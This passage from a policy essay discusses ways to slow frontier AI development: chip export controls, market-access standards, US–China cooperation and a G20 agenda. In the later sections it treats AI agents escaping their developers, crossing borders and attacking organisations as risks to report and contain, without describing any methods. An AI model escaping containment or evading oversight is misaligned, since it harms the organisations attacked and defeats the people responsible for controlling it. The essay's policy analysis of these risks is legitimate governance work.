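**Export controls.** Tighter limits on chip sales could lengthen the American lead over China and allow more time for precaution. Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Mowshowitz identifies the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts as bills he supports for this purpose. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has opposed him on China throughout 2026. Nvidia has a commercial interest, but controls do encourage China to develop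 its own chips and may make it less willing to cooperate on safety.

**Market access.** A government can require any company that sells to its citizens to meet its standards, even if the company is based abroad. The EU's AI Act already applies to American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe. These conditions could also cover development. American drug inspectors visit foreign factories that supply the United States, and an AI regulator could similarly refuse models from companies that don't let anyone inspect how they contain their tests, so careless developers would lose customers.

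This works best for a large market and for models sold as a service. It has no effect on a developer that gives its weights away or works only for its own government. Smaller countries have less influence, even over friendly companies. For example, White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing.

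### Prospects for an agreement

If the United States and China slowed down together, neither would have to give up its position. In China's first response to Amodei, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused American organisations of "fearmongering" and said that China had no plans to slow down. Around the same time, however, White noted that Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, had warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party through cyberattacks. If China's government fears losing control, it also has a reason to worry about AI systems that escape their developers.

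The two countries have since taken a small step. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. That summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies also signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development.

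Those tools matter because a limit on development is difficult to check. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but they would have trouble telling from outside whether its chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Evaluators inside a company could tell, but either government seems unlikely to admit the other's inspectors to its best laboratories soon. Until someone finds a less intrusive method, each country would have to trust the other not to cheat.

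Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, which gives it a chance to put AI on the agenda of a group that includes the United States and China. The host cannot bind other members, and joint statements need everyone's agreement, so a ban on superintelligence would stand little chance. Britain would do better to seek narrow commitments that do not require anyone to slow down. Governments could agree on what counts as a serious incident, promise to warn one another when an agent escapes across a border, and set minimum standards for containing dangerous tests. A promise to report escapes needs less trust than a limit on training, because an organisation attacked by an agent can often report the incident itself.
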